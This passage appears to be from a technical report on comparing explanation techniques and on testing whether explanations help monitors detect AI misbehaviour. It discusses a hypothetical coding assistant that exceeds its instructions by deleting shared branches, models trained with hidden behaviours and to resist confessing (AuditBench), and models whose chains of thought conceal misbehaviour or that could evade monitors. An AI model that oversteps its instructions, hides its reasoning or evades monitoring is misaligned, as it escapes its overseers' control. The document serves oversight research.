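Klein and colleagues criticise the usual practice of averaging normalised scores from a few metrics. Their own scheme has five steps:

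1. Rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. Take the median over the 50 inputs for each combination.
3. Average those medians over the datasets and models for one type of data.
4. Rank the methods on each metric.
5. Report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks.

The median keeps a few extreme inputs from dominating, and the ranks remove differences in scale between metrics. Reporting the standard deviation is most useful, because a team would see from it that LRP attention needs caution.

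The paper describes step 1 in two different ways. In one place, it rescales scores within each metric and dataset, which keeps the methods comparable. In its flow chart, it rescales the 50 scores of each combination separately, and each combination contains only one method. If one method scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three inputs and another scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, rescaling them separately turns both sets into 0, 0.5 and 1, which erases the better method's advantage. The first version is therefore the better one to copy.

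Tied scores may also have distorted the average ranks for three-dimensional volumes. Three of the eleven faithfulness metrics ranked all 17 methods in exactly the same order, which mostly matches the order in which the paper lists the methods. Software that breaks ties by list position would produce this pattern, although there may be another cause. Without those three metrics, DeepLIFT's mean rank improves from 7.2 to 5.0, which moves it from fifth place to first.

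Klein and colleagues mainly recommend expected gradients, which averages attributions over many baselines instead of relying on one. They report that it consistently ranks among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness, but in their table it ranked second for faithfulness on images, fourth on volumes and joint eighth out of 14 on point clouds. It was the only method whose metrics agreed in every image setting, so it seems a reasonable first choice for image classifiers like those in the paper, though not necessarily for models that write text.

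### Meta-Rank

Another way to combine results is to count how often each technique beats each of the others. Duan, Li and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), did this for eight attribution methods on image classifiers. They used 13 pairs of a dataset and a model, and removed either the most or the least important pixels first, which made 26 test cases. If P is the share of cases in which method p beats method q, their system, Meta-Rank, looks for scores κ that satisfy

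κₚ − κ_q = log(P ÷ (1 − P))

for every pair of methods. The equations rarely all hold at once, so the scores have to be a compromise. In the example of the three techniques, B beats C on two of three metrics, B beats A on two, and C beats A on two. Each pair has odds of 2 to 1, and log 2 is about 0.69. The scores that fit best are 0.46 for B, 0 for C and −0.46 for A, the same order as the mean ranks. A technique that won every case would have infinite odds, so the method also needs a cap or a small correction, and the size of this correction affects the score.

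Input × gradient, which multiplies each input by the model's sensitivity to it, came first with 2.32. Integrated gradients scored 2.07, DeepLIFT 1.08 and the last method −3.97. The gap between the first two methods is very small. With natural logarithms, a difference of 0.25 means the first method would beat the second in about 56% of cases (14 or 15 of the 26).

Duan and colleagues built the leaderboard because rankings changed so much between test cases. They counted a correlation above 0.8 between two rankings as strong.

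| What changed between the two rankings | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| The model | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Removing the most or the least important pixels first | 0 of 9 |

Rankings were far more stable between versions of one model saved at different points in its training. For the model shown, the final ranking differed by only one change from the rankings halfway and three-quarters of the way through training.

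Klein and colleagues, by contrast, found that rankings mostly carried over between datasets and models. The two results may be compatible, because Klein and colleagues compared ranks already averaged over several metrics, which smooths out many of the changes that Duan and colleagues saw between individual tests. An averaged ranking is more stable, but it is a less reliable guide to the result of any single test on a new model.

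The studies do agree that input × gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are the top three of the six attribution methods that both tested on images. On documents, however, Saifullah and colleagues found input × gradient and DeepLIFT among the lowest-ranked methods on most metrics, so an average over many image classifiers would have misled a team working with forms and receipts.

### Ranking before or after averaging

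LATEC averages scores over datasets and models before it ranks the methods, whereas Saifullah and colleagues rank first and average afterwards. They do this because a metric can have different scales in different settings, so averaging the scores directly could give some settings more weight than others.

Averaging the scores before ranking the techniques can produce a different winner from ranking them on each dataset first. Suppose one technique scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 on three datasets and another scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. The first wins if the team averages first, because its average is 0.50 against 0.43. The second wins if the team ranks first, because it scores higher on two of the three datasets. If the coding assistant mostly meets requests like those in the first dataset, the team should weight the datasets by how common each type of request is instead of using either result.

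### How uncertain an average is

When averages are reported without an error estimate, readers may treat small gaps between them as meaningful. Klein and colleagues measure uncertainty by the standard deviation between metrics, which shows how much the metrics disagree but not whether the ranking would be the same with 50 new images.

The bootstrap estimates this second kind of uncertainty. Suppose the coding team has scored A, B and C on 500 prompts. It would:

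1. Draw 500 prompts at random from the 500, allowing repeats.
2. Recalculate the averages for all three techniques on this new set, including the scaling and ranking.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each technique comes first.

If B came first in 58% of the draws, C in 39% and A in 3%, the team should report that B and C are too close to rank, even if B's average is higher.

All three techniques need to be scored on the same prompts in each draw. Hard prompts tend to lower every technique's score, so comparing on the same prompts cancels much of this variation. Suppose each technique's scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 across 400 prompts, and B's and C's scores have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference between their averages is about 0.009 with shared prompts and 0.021 with separate ones. A lead of 0.03 is convincing with shared prompts but could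 easily be chance with separate ones.

Prompts from one source also resemble each other. Suppose the team tests on six software projects with 1,000 prompts each. B's average lead over C is 0.03, but the lead varies between projects with a standard deviation of 0.05, and between prompts within a project with a standard deviation of 0.19. If the team treats all 6,000 prompts as independent, the standard error is about 0.0025, and the lead is about 12 times the standard error. If it treats the projects as groups, the standard error is about 0.02, and the lead is only one and a half times the standard error. The second standard error is the right one for predicting what will happen on a seventh project. To get it from a bootstrap, the team would draw projects at random first and then prompts within each. With only six projects, even this estimate would be rough. The same reasoning applies to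 models when a benchmark tests several.

### Tests and ties

Saifullah and colleagues use significance tests to decide which differences in rank to take seriously. They first use a Friedman test to check whether all the methods could be equally good. If that looks unlikely, they compare the methods in pairs with Wilcoxon signed-rank tests. Their 13 methods make 78 pairs, so they apply Holm's correction, which raises the standard of evidence to account for the number of comparisons. They show the results in critical difference diagrams, which place the methods along a line by mean rank, with a bar across each group of methods that do not differ significantly.

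The bars matter as much as the ranks. On one of their metrics, KernelSHAP ranked above integrated gradients, but a bar joined the two. A reader who saw only the ranks would wrongly conclude that KernelSHAP performed better. Bars can also overlap, so that B is level with both A and C while A and C differ from each other, which leaves no single correct way to divide the techniques into tiers.

Such tests cannot detect any difference if a team has too few settings. The smallest p-value the Wilcoxon test can give for n settings is 2 ÷ 2ⁿ, when one technique beats another in all of them. For five settings this is 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. With three techniques and Holm's correction, the first comparison has to reach 0.05 ÷ 3, or about 0.017, which takes at least seven settings. With 13 techniques, it takes at least twelve. The tests also assume that the settings are independent,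 but benchmarks often reuse the same datasets with several models, so some differences that pass the test may be less certain than they appear.

A tie in these tests means only that they did not find a clear difference between two techniques. The techniques might be equally faithful, or the benchmark might be too small to show a difference. The bootstrap interval for the difference in their scores helps to distinguish these cases. An interval from −0.01 to 0.01 suggests that the choice hardly matters on that metric, while one from −0.2 to 0.2 suggests that the team needs more data. In either case, the team can reasonably choose between tied techniques on cost.

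### Merging explanations

Averaging faithfulness scores helps a team choose a technique. This is different from averaging the explanations themselves, which combines several explanations of the same output into a new one that must be scored for faithfulness separately.

Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, use scores to decide how much each explanation should count. For every prediction, they score three explanations on faithfulness, stability and complexity. One of their weighting rules, TOPSIS, rescales the scores and measures how far each explanation is from the best value on every metric (d⁺) and from the worst value on every metric (d⁻):

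weight = d⁻ ÷ (d⁺ + d⁻)

If the three metrics count equally, the scores at the start of this section give A a weight of 0.30, B 0.70 and C 0.67. Each explanation gives every feature a value of 1 ÷ rank², and a feature's merged score is the weighted sum of its values. The rankings below are invented for the branch request.

| Words | Rank in A | Rank in B | Rank in C | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
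| clean up | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.15 |
| old | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.85 |
| branches | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.28 |

The merged explanation puts "clean up" first, although B, the explanation with the most weight, does not. Chatterjee and colleagues have a modest goal for the merged explanation, mainly to avoid the worst value on any metric. That may suit a team that wants to avoid bad explanations, but meeting this goal does not make it better than the best explanation the team already had.

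In April 2026, Xu, Anguita and colleagues, in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, tested whether merging explanations can beat the best single one. They ranked image patches with ten attribution methods, then merged the rankings by simple averaging or by one of four voting rules. They also tried a filtered version of each voting rule, which merged only the top few explanations. They chose how many by checking whether the explanations' distances from the merged ranking fit the voting rules' assumption that large distances are much rarer than small ones.

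The table gives their results for one model on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Both scores come from masking the patches that the explanation ranks highest, and Xu and colleagues mark lower values as better.

| Explanation | Fidelity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Best single explanation | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Simple average of all | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Voting, all explanations | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.42 to 0.47 |
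| Voting, filtered explanations | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 to 0.43 |

Merging all the explanations gave worse fidelity and consistency scores than using the best single explanation. With filtering, the merged explanations beat the best single one on fidelity, but not on consistency. On a set of skin images, the filtered versions did better on both. Xu and colleagues call this a clear improvement, which seems too strong given the ImageNet consistency scores. Much of the gain may also have come from leaving out weak explanations, whether or not the rest followed the assumed pattern.

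For the coding assistant, a merged map would mean running every component technique on every request the monitor checks. The team would need to show that the merged map beats its best single technique on prompts it did not use to choose the components or their weights.

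## Comparing techniques of different kinds

A team choosing what its monitor reads has to compare importance maps with chains of thought and activation readers. Suppose the team finds a map that scores 0.8 on comprehensiveness, a model whose chains of thought score 0.8 on a hint test, and a circuit that scores 0.8 on recovery.

| Technique | Claim | What the tester changes | What 0.8 means |
|---|---|---|---|
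| Importance map | These words made the command likely | Removes the marked words | The command's probability falls by 0.8 |
| Chain of thought | The text mentions what influenced the answer | Adds a hint to the prompt | The text acknowledges the hint in 80% of the cases where the answer switched to it |
| Circuit | These components carry out the behaviour | Replaces activations outside the circuit | The circuit alone keeps 80% of the behaviour |

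The first score is a fall in probability, the second a share of cases, and the third a ratio of differences in raw scores. Their average is also 0.8, but it does not measure anything. There is no way to work out how much extra recovery would make up for one more unacknowledged hint.

Uninformative explanations also score differently on different tests. For the branch request, an explanation that marks the whole prompt reaches 0.8 on comprehensiveness. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) analyses tests that insert a word into the input and check whether the model's self-explanation mentions it. The simplest test counts only the insertions that changed the answer, so an explanation that repeats the entire input gets a perfect 1. Another test measures the correlation between a word changing the answer and the explanation mentioning it, and there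 an uninformative explanation scores 0. A third has a minimum score of 0.5. A score of 0.8 could therefore be worthless on the first test but excellent on the second.

Even two scores for the same chain of thought can measure different properties. Siegel and colleagues distinguish whether the answer depends on the reasoning from whether the reasoning accurately describes how the model decided. A self-explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it, but may still describe the decision accurately. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) similarly distinguishes testing how the model decides given a chain of thought, which is done by editing that text, from testing how it writes an explanation once the answer is fixed.

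### The three choices in a faithfulness test

Shanklin and colleagues provide a framework for working out why two tests disagree. They describe a faithfulness test as three choices:

faithfulness = A[ℓ(ω)], with comparisons ω drawn from ν

Here ν determines which altered inputs the tester compares with the original, ℓ evaluates the model's response to each one, and A combines the results into a score.

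| Test | Comparisons (ν) | Response in the explanation's favour (ℓ) | Combination (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the marked words | The model's score falls | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the marked words | The model's score stays high | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replace random sets of words | The fall tracks the attributions | Correlation |

They rebuilt eight metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The metrics fell into three groups. The first tests whether attributions predict changes in the score, the second tests whether disturbing the marked features changes the score, and the third tests whether the marked features are enough to support the score.

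Metrics could disagree because they use different concepts of faithfulness, because they test different claims, or because they measure the same claim with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight metrics disagree mostly because they test different claims. An importance map could mean either that the command depends on certain words or that those words are enough to produce it, so the tester has to decide which claim to test. More accurate measurement would not settle that choice, so the team has to justify it by how it will use the explanation.

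The framework covers only feature attributions and sets of selected words, and only tests that change the input. It excludes circuit tests, which change the model's activations. The disagreement may also be deeper for circuits. Shanklin and colleagues note that one concept of faithfulness could require the model's internal computation to run through the explanation, while another requires only that removing the explanation lowers the score. A team comparing a circuit with an importance map may have to choose between these concepts before it can choose a test.

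### The credit-denial case

Shanklin and colleagues apply the framework to a procedure proposed by researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank. US lenders who refuse credit must state the principal reasons. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in their risk scores among factors such as credit history. Each factor's share is its average effect over every order in which the factors could change, and the procedure reports the factors with the largest shares.

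In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone.

| Factor | Share of the difference | Fall in risk score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice limited to two reasons would list missed payments and credit inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that record.

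Ranking factors by the effect of correcting them one at a time also fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, just as removing one word at a time does. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't settle how to treat joint effects. They are more confident that the reference profile should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the applicant fell short. The bank's researchers allow this but use a much stronger profile in their illustration.

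The coding team can justify its choices in the same way. An engineer who wants to reword the assistant's instructions needs to know which single change would have prevented the command. A sensible reference would be a similar request where the assistant deleted only local branches.

### Different coverage and different cases

Two techniques' averages on the same test are comparable only if both techniques were scored on the same cases. Suppose the team uses a prediction test on 100 requests, but the provider releases chains of thought only for the 80 routine ones. The average for chains of thought would then cover only those 80 requests, while another technique's average could cover all 100.

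| Technique | 80 routine requests | 20 unusual requests | Average over available cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance map | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Chain of thought | 0.85 | Not available | 0.85 |

The chain of thought has the higher average, but the map scores higher on the 80 requests that both cover. The team should compare the two on those requests and report the chain's 80% coverage separately. If a missing explanation is as bad as a useless one, the team can score each missing case as 0, which lowers the chain's average to 0.68.

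Hint tests can hide this problem because they keep only the cases where the hint changed the answer. Two models given the same 500 questions may therefore be scored on different questions.

The mix of easy and hard cases can also reverse the ranking of two techniques, even when both cover every case. This can happen, for example, when two studies use the same test on different mixes.

| Technique | Easy cases | Hard cases | Mix in the study | Average |
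|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | 0.90 | 0.50 | 80 easy, 20 hard | 0.82 |
| Activation oracle | 0.95 | 0.60 | 20 easy, 80 hard | 0.67 |

The oracle is better on both types of case but has the lower average. If 90% of the team's own requests are easy, the averages become 0.86 for the self-explanation and 0.92 for the oracle.

Some metrics have a similar problem built in. In Siegel and colleagues' correlation test, let h be the share of influential words that the explanation mentions, m the share of uninfluential words that it mentions, and k the ratio of influential to uninfluential words in the test. The score is

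correlation = √k(h − m) ÷ √((kh + m)(k(1 − h) + 1 − m))

The formula gives these scores for two invented styles of explanation.

| Style | h | m | Score if half the words are influential | Score if one in ten is influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Brief | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

The brief style now scores higher, though neither style has changed, because mentioning uninfluential words lowers the score more when most words are uninfluential. The value of k depends mainly on which words the tester inserts, and random insertions rarely change an answer. Siegel and colleagues propose a metric that avoids this dependence. The tester asks the model for both brief and detailed explanations and scores the trade-off between h and m.

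### Averages that hide a shared failure

Averaging scores across different kinds of technique can hide the fact that none of them does what the team needs. Suppose the map, the chain of thought and the circuit each score 0.8 on their own tests. The team wants to know when the assistant had information that the user meant only local branches but deleted the shared ones anyway. In ten cases where it is known to have had this information, the map reveals it in none, the chain of thought in two and the circuit in one. The average score is 0.8, but even the best technique misses eight of the ten cases.

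Higher faithfulness scores do not reliably lead to better results on a task. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) put explanations into prompts as worked examples, using six benchmarks and four models. Choosing the self-explanations with the highest faithfulness scores improved accuracy slightly on average, but could lower it depending on the metric, task and model. The two faithfulness metrics could also disagree substantially, which changed the examples selected.

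### Prediction as a common yardstick

Techniques of different kinds may still be comparable by what their explanations let someone do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* argues that they can be compared on simulatability, which prediction tests measure. Applying one such test to every type of explanation is called unified simulatability. The test can be applied to any explanation that can be shown to an observer, including a probe score.

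The study tested three open-weight models on 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. The observer, GPT-5-mini, was given the passage, a question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions when the observer was also given an explanation of the first answer.

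| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Attribution: most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Attribution: sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Self-explanation written afterwards | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Attribution: most important words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

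Chains of thought helped most, but the results do not support ranking written explanations above feature attributions, because the best form of attribution helped much more than the self-explanations did. The worst form of attribution did not help. How the researchers presented an explanation mattered about as much as which kind it was.

Much of the gain from chains of thought may also have come from information about the passage. Llama's chains improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2 on average. Mayne and colleagues found a similar result in their control, where another model's explanation produced most of the Normalized Simulatability Gain, the share of prediction errors removed.

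The researchers also tested a second version of the measure, training a small model to imitate the larger one with and without the larger model's explanations. The two versions produced similar rankings for chains of thought, but their correlation was weak or negative for attributions presented through fixed templates. A team could therefore reach different conclusions about attributions depending on whether its observer reads the explanations or is trained on them.

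### When the observer ignores the explanation

An observer may be able to predict the model's decisions without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* with feature attributions, written explanations and concepts extracted from activations. The observers were language models that first saw examples of a text classifier's decisions with explanations, then predicted its decisions on new texts without explanations.

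The classifier was right on half the test texts and wrong on the other half, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, observers that saw only the task and the names of the classes scored above 0.7. They must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, since (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. Three of the four observers did a little better with explanations, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse.

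The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference. In a test on short biographies, one method described the concept for dentists with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" and treated them as evidence against the class, but both averaged 0.712. Explanations helped most when the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance.

Hiding the class names created another problem, because observers had to learn what labels such as "Class 1" meant. Poché and colleagues added a dummy explanation that gave only the actual name of the predicted class. It beat every real concept method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

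These observers had at most about 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might use explanations better. But the problem is still relevant to the coding assistant, since a good observer can guess that it will run the tests when asked. The team should include many requests where the assistant did something unexpected, as well as a dummy explanation that reveals the answer without explaining it. Otherwise a technique could score well on routine requests and still fail to help with oversteps.

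### Finding planted behaviours

Tools can also be compared by how much they help an investigator find a behaviour that researchers have trained into a model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models by giving Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or showing a bias against AI regulation. They made four versions for each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then applying weaker or stronger training against confessing.

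The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (pieces of text), it made ten guesses about the behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The agent did 16 runs per model with each tool.

The tools came in three categories. Black-box tools changed how the investigator prompted the model, for instance by writing the first words of its reply (prefilling). White-box tools used the model's activations and included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations. Scaffolded black-box tools had another model generate many varied prompts for the investigator.

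| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded generation of user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from an automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The scaffolded tools did best, although they collect examples of the model's output rather than explain it. Activation oracles and a form of steering based on prefilling were the best white-box tools, but neither matched the scaffolded tools. The gap of 1 point or less between the unscaffolded tools and no tool is too small to be meaningful, since the 896 runs per tool covered only 14 behaviours.

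The value of white-box tools depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target model.

| Training | Average change from adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|
| Documents, weaker training against confessing | +6.7 points |
| Conversations, weaker training against confessing | Less than 1 point |
| Documents, stronger training against confessing | −3.5 points |
| Conversations, stronger training against confessing | −3.8 points |

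Each group contains 14 models, so the overall average is within half a point of zero. Someone who saw only that average would miss a useful gain on one group and losses on two others. The results also varied by behaviour. On models trained with documents and the weaker method, the investigator found the bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs without a tool, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an oracle. None of the white-box tools helped the investigator find a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, but scaffolded generation of user messages revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

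### Good evidence that goes unused

A tool can produce relevant evidence without helping the investigator, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. The investigator never used unscaffolded text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Steering models towards honesty produced confessions to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

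The main advantage of using AuditBench to compare techniques is that it catches these failures, which a faithfulness score for the tool alone would miss. It also includes a condition with no extra tool, which did better than several of the tools. But a stronger investigator might make better use of the evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. They also acknowledge that behaviours created by narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge naturally, and that their main results rest on one base model.

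AuditBench also cannot rank all three kinds of technique, because it compares activation readers with ways of prompting a model and includes no feature attributions or chains of thought. Finding a persistent habit over a long investigation is also different from judging a single command in the moment, so a tool that fails in AuditBench could still be useful in a monitor, or the reverse.

### One number, a profile or no ranking

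How a team should report a comparison depends on what the techniques' scores have in common.

| Report | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One number | The techniques took the same test on the same cases, and the intended use justifies the test and the weights | Share of planted behaviours found by one investigator |
| A profile of scores | The tests measure different things, and the team needs to know each of them | Disclosure of hints, effect on prediction, and coverage |
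| No ranking | The techniques share no relevant test, or their order changes between equally reasonable tests or case mixes | Comprehensiveness of 0.8 against circuit recovery of 0.8 |

Every score needs an uncertainty estimate, whether it is reported alone or in a profile of several scores. Each score in a profile should also come with the score of an uninformative explanation and separate results for easy and hard cases. If one technique is at least as good as the others on every measure the team needs, the team can choose it without weighting the measures. Otherwise, the team has to decide which measure matters most. For a production monitor, that is how well it detects the target behaviour in live use.

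## Testing whether an explanation improves detection

An explanation improves detection if a monitor catches more of the target behaviour with it than without it, at the same false positive rate. Faithfulness metrics evaluate the explanation, not the monitor's performance, so a team has to measure detection separately.

### Monitorability and faithfulness

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a target behaviour from what it reads. Li and colleagues, in their paper on chain-of-thought oversight, call a behaviour monitorable for a class of monitors if a monitor in that class beats a baseline on held-out cases, which are cases not used to build or tune it. Faithfulness depends only on the explanation and the model it describes, while monitorability also depends on the behaviour and the monitor.

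A faithful explanation can therefore be useless to a monitor. Suppose the coding assistant's chain of thought accurately states that it will "push the deletions upstream", but the monitor does not interpret "upstream" as the shared server. Unfaithful explanations can also help with detection. If the claim that branches "had been idle for months" appears mainly when the assistant deletes branches it should have left alone, the monitor can treat that claim as a warning sign even though it is false.

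Li and colleagues looked for such gaps in real models. In one study, the open-weight model DeepSeek-14B checked code for security flaws. They trained a probe to detect claims in its reasoning that it had found a flaw, then ablated the probe's direction in 59 cases. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of them, compared with 5 to 11 when they ablated random directions. It also removed the claim in 13 of the 27 cases where it had originally appeared. Li and colleagues treat this as causal evidence relevant to faithfulness, but it is weak. The p-values were 0.051 and 0.034, without correction for multiple tests, and only 36 of the 59 cases gave comparable verdicts.

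The three-model jury wrongly accepted the argument about null characters in a larger test, where it graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect with access to the reference answer. Its grades matched the human labels in 42% of the 59 held-out cases, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53%.

That comparison makes the jury look worse than it was. By design, the test set had a high share of cases that the monitor had got wrong. When Li and colleagues merged "partially correct" with "incorrect", accuracy rose to 66%, above the 53% baseline, although the difference was not statistically significant. Their table of grades shows that if the jury had raised an alert for every analysis it did not grade as correct, it would have caught 25 of the 28 flawed analyses but also flagged 17 of the 31 sound ones. The jury's main problem as a monitor was therefore false alarms,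 which the accuracy figure does not reveal.

The study's main point does not depend on the ablation result. An analysis of the code can be right or wrong regardless of whether it reflects the model's computation, so unfaithful reasoning cannot explain the jury's mistakes. Human experts with the same information agreed with each other moderately well (a Cohen's κ of 0.56), while the jury's agreement with them was only about 0.15. A team that responded by looking for more faithful explanations would not be addressing the cause of the jury's mistakes.

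The other study showed the reverse. Li and colleagues told DeepSeek-14B that an expert favoured a wrong option, and used a language model as a monitor to detect when this had changed the answer. The monitor classified all 22 test cases correctly. However, the monitor was also given the correct answers, and the test included only cases where DeepSeek-14B had either answered correctly or switched to the hinted option. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the test does not show that the reasoning helped the monitor.

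The monitor's success also did not show that the reasoning was faithful. In a larger set of cases, 73% of the chains mentioned the expert, but seven attempts to find a specific place in the model where the hint had its effect failed. Li and colleagues conclude only that the reasoning has not been verified as faithful.

### When the explanation lacks the information

Faithfulness still matters for monitoring, because a monitor cannot learn about a decisive factor from an explanation that omits it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases where a misleading hint had influenced a model. In 11.8% of those cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint.

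Newer models may reveal less about their misbehaviour in their chains of thought. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's chains of thought contain less incriminating information than those of earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, a finding based largely on tests in which the models were told to try.

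Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derive a limit on how much a chain of thought can help. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought, and Y whether the output shows the target behaviour. The gain δ is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads both the prompt and the chain, minus the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads only the prompt. They prove that

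0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

where I(Y; Z | X), the conditional mutual information, measures how much the chain reveals about Y beyond what the prompt already does. If it is 0, no monitor can gain anything from reading the chain. If it is 0.005 (using natural logarithms), the gain is at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

The output can depend heavily on a chain of thought that doesn't improve detection. Suppose the assistant's chain determines the order in which the command lists the branches, but doesn't reveal whether the command will delete shared ones. Editing the chain would change the command, so the chain would pass a reasoning intervention, but reading it wouldn't help anyone detect an overstep.

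Real monitors also perform worse than the best possible monitor. Anwar and colleagues attribute this to two errors they call the information gap and the elicitation error. The table lists both errors alongside the case where the information is missing.

| Problem | Branch example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The information is missing | The chain contains nothing about the shared server | Another explanation technique |
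| The monitor misreads what the model will do (information gap) | The monitor does not know that "upstream" means the shared server | A monitor that knows the model or the project better |
| The monitor misjudges what the model does (elicitation error) | The monitor expects the shared branches to go, but thinks "clean up" permits it | Clearer instructions or a stronger monitor |

Anwar and colleagues expect the elicitation error to be the larger of the two for current models, which have little ability to hide reasoning in innocent-looking text. The security jury's results seem consistent with this, since the jury had everything it needed and still misjudged the analyses.

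Their framework also assumes that the prompt and the output together determine whether the target behaviour occurred. If that is true of the branch request, a perfect monitor that reads the request and the command gains nothing from the chain. The chain could still help an imperfect monitor, or let the monitor raise an alert before the command runs. It could also help if the target cannot be determined from the command alone, such as whether the assistant had information that the user meant only local branches.

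*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that access to an agent's chain of thought improved detection when the reasoning revealed a hidden side task that the agent's commands did not. The study's main setting still uses monitors that read only actions, because reasoning can be unavailable or unfaithful.

A team can check explanations for missing information before it has any labelled cases. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate each chain of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output). Low coverage is a reason for concern, but high coverage does not show that the chain would improve detection, because the ratings don't test whether a monitor can detect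 a target behaviour.

### The with-and-without test

To find out whether an explanation helps, the team can run the same monitor on the same cases with and without it:

1. Define the target behaviour and label the cases without looking at the explanations.
2. Set some cases aside, preferably whole software projects, and use the rest for development.
3. Build two versions of the monitor from the same model. One reads the request and the command, and the other also reads the explanation.
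4. Adjust both versions on the development cases, with equal effort, until they have the same false positive rate.
5. Run both on the held-out cases and report the difference in recall, with an interval.

The labels in step 1 should come from evidence such as the user's own account of what they wanted. If the labellers read the explanations, a persuasive excuse could mislead both them and the monitor, and the monitor's mistake would then count as a success.

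Step 4 matters because extra text may simply make the monitor flag more cases. If the explanation raises recall from 65% to 73% but also raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%, the team might have achieved the same recall without it by lowering the monitor's threshold. The team should also confirm on the held-out cases that the false positive rates with and without the explanation are still close.

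For example, suppose the held-out set contains 200 oversteps and the two versions have equal false positive rates.

| | Caught with the explanation | Missed with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Caught without it | 122 | 8 |
| Missed without it | 24 | 46 |

Recall is 130 ÷ 200 = 65% without the explanation and 146 ÷ 200 = 73% with it, a gain of 8 percentage points. Both versions were tested on the same cases, so the uncertainty in the gain comes from the 32 cases on which they differed. If the cases are independent, a standard 95% interval for the gain is roughly 3 to 13 points.

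The team should read the 8 cases that the monitor caught only without the explanation. In some of them, an excuse in the explanation may have led the monitor to approve a bad command. If those 8 are the most damaging oversteps in the set, the explanation may do more harm than good despite the overall gain in detection.

To help identify the source of a gain in recall, the team can run a control in which the monitor receives an explanation from a different request of the same type. If recall rises just as much, the gain does not come from what the explanation reveals about the request being checked. It may be that the monitor checks more thoroughly when it has more text to process.

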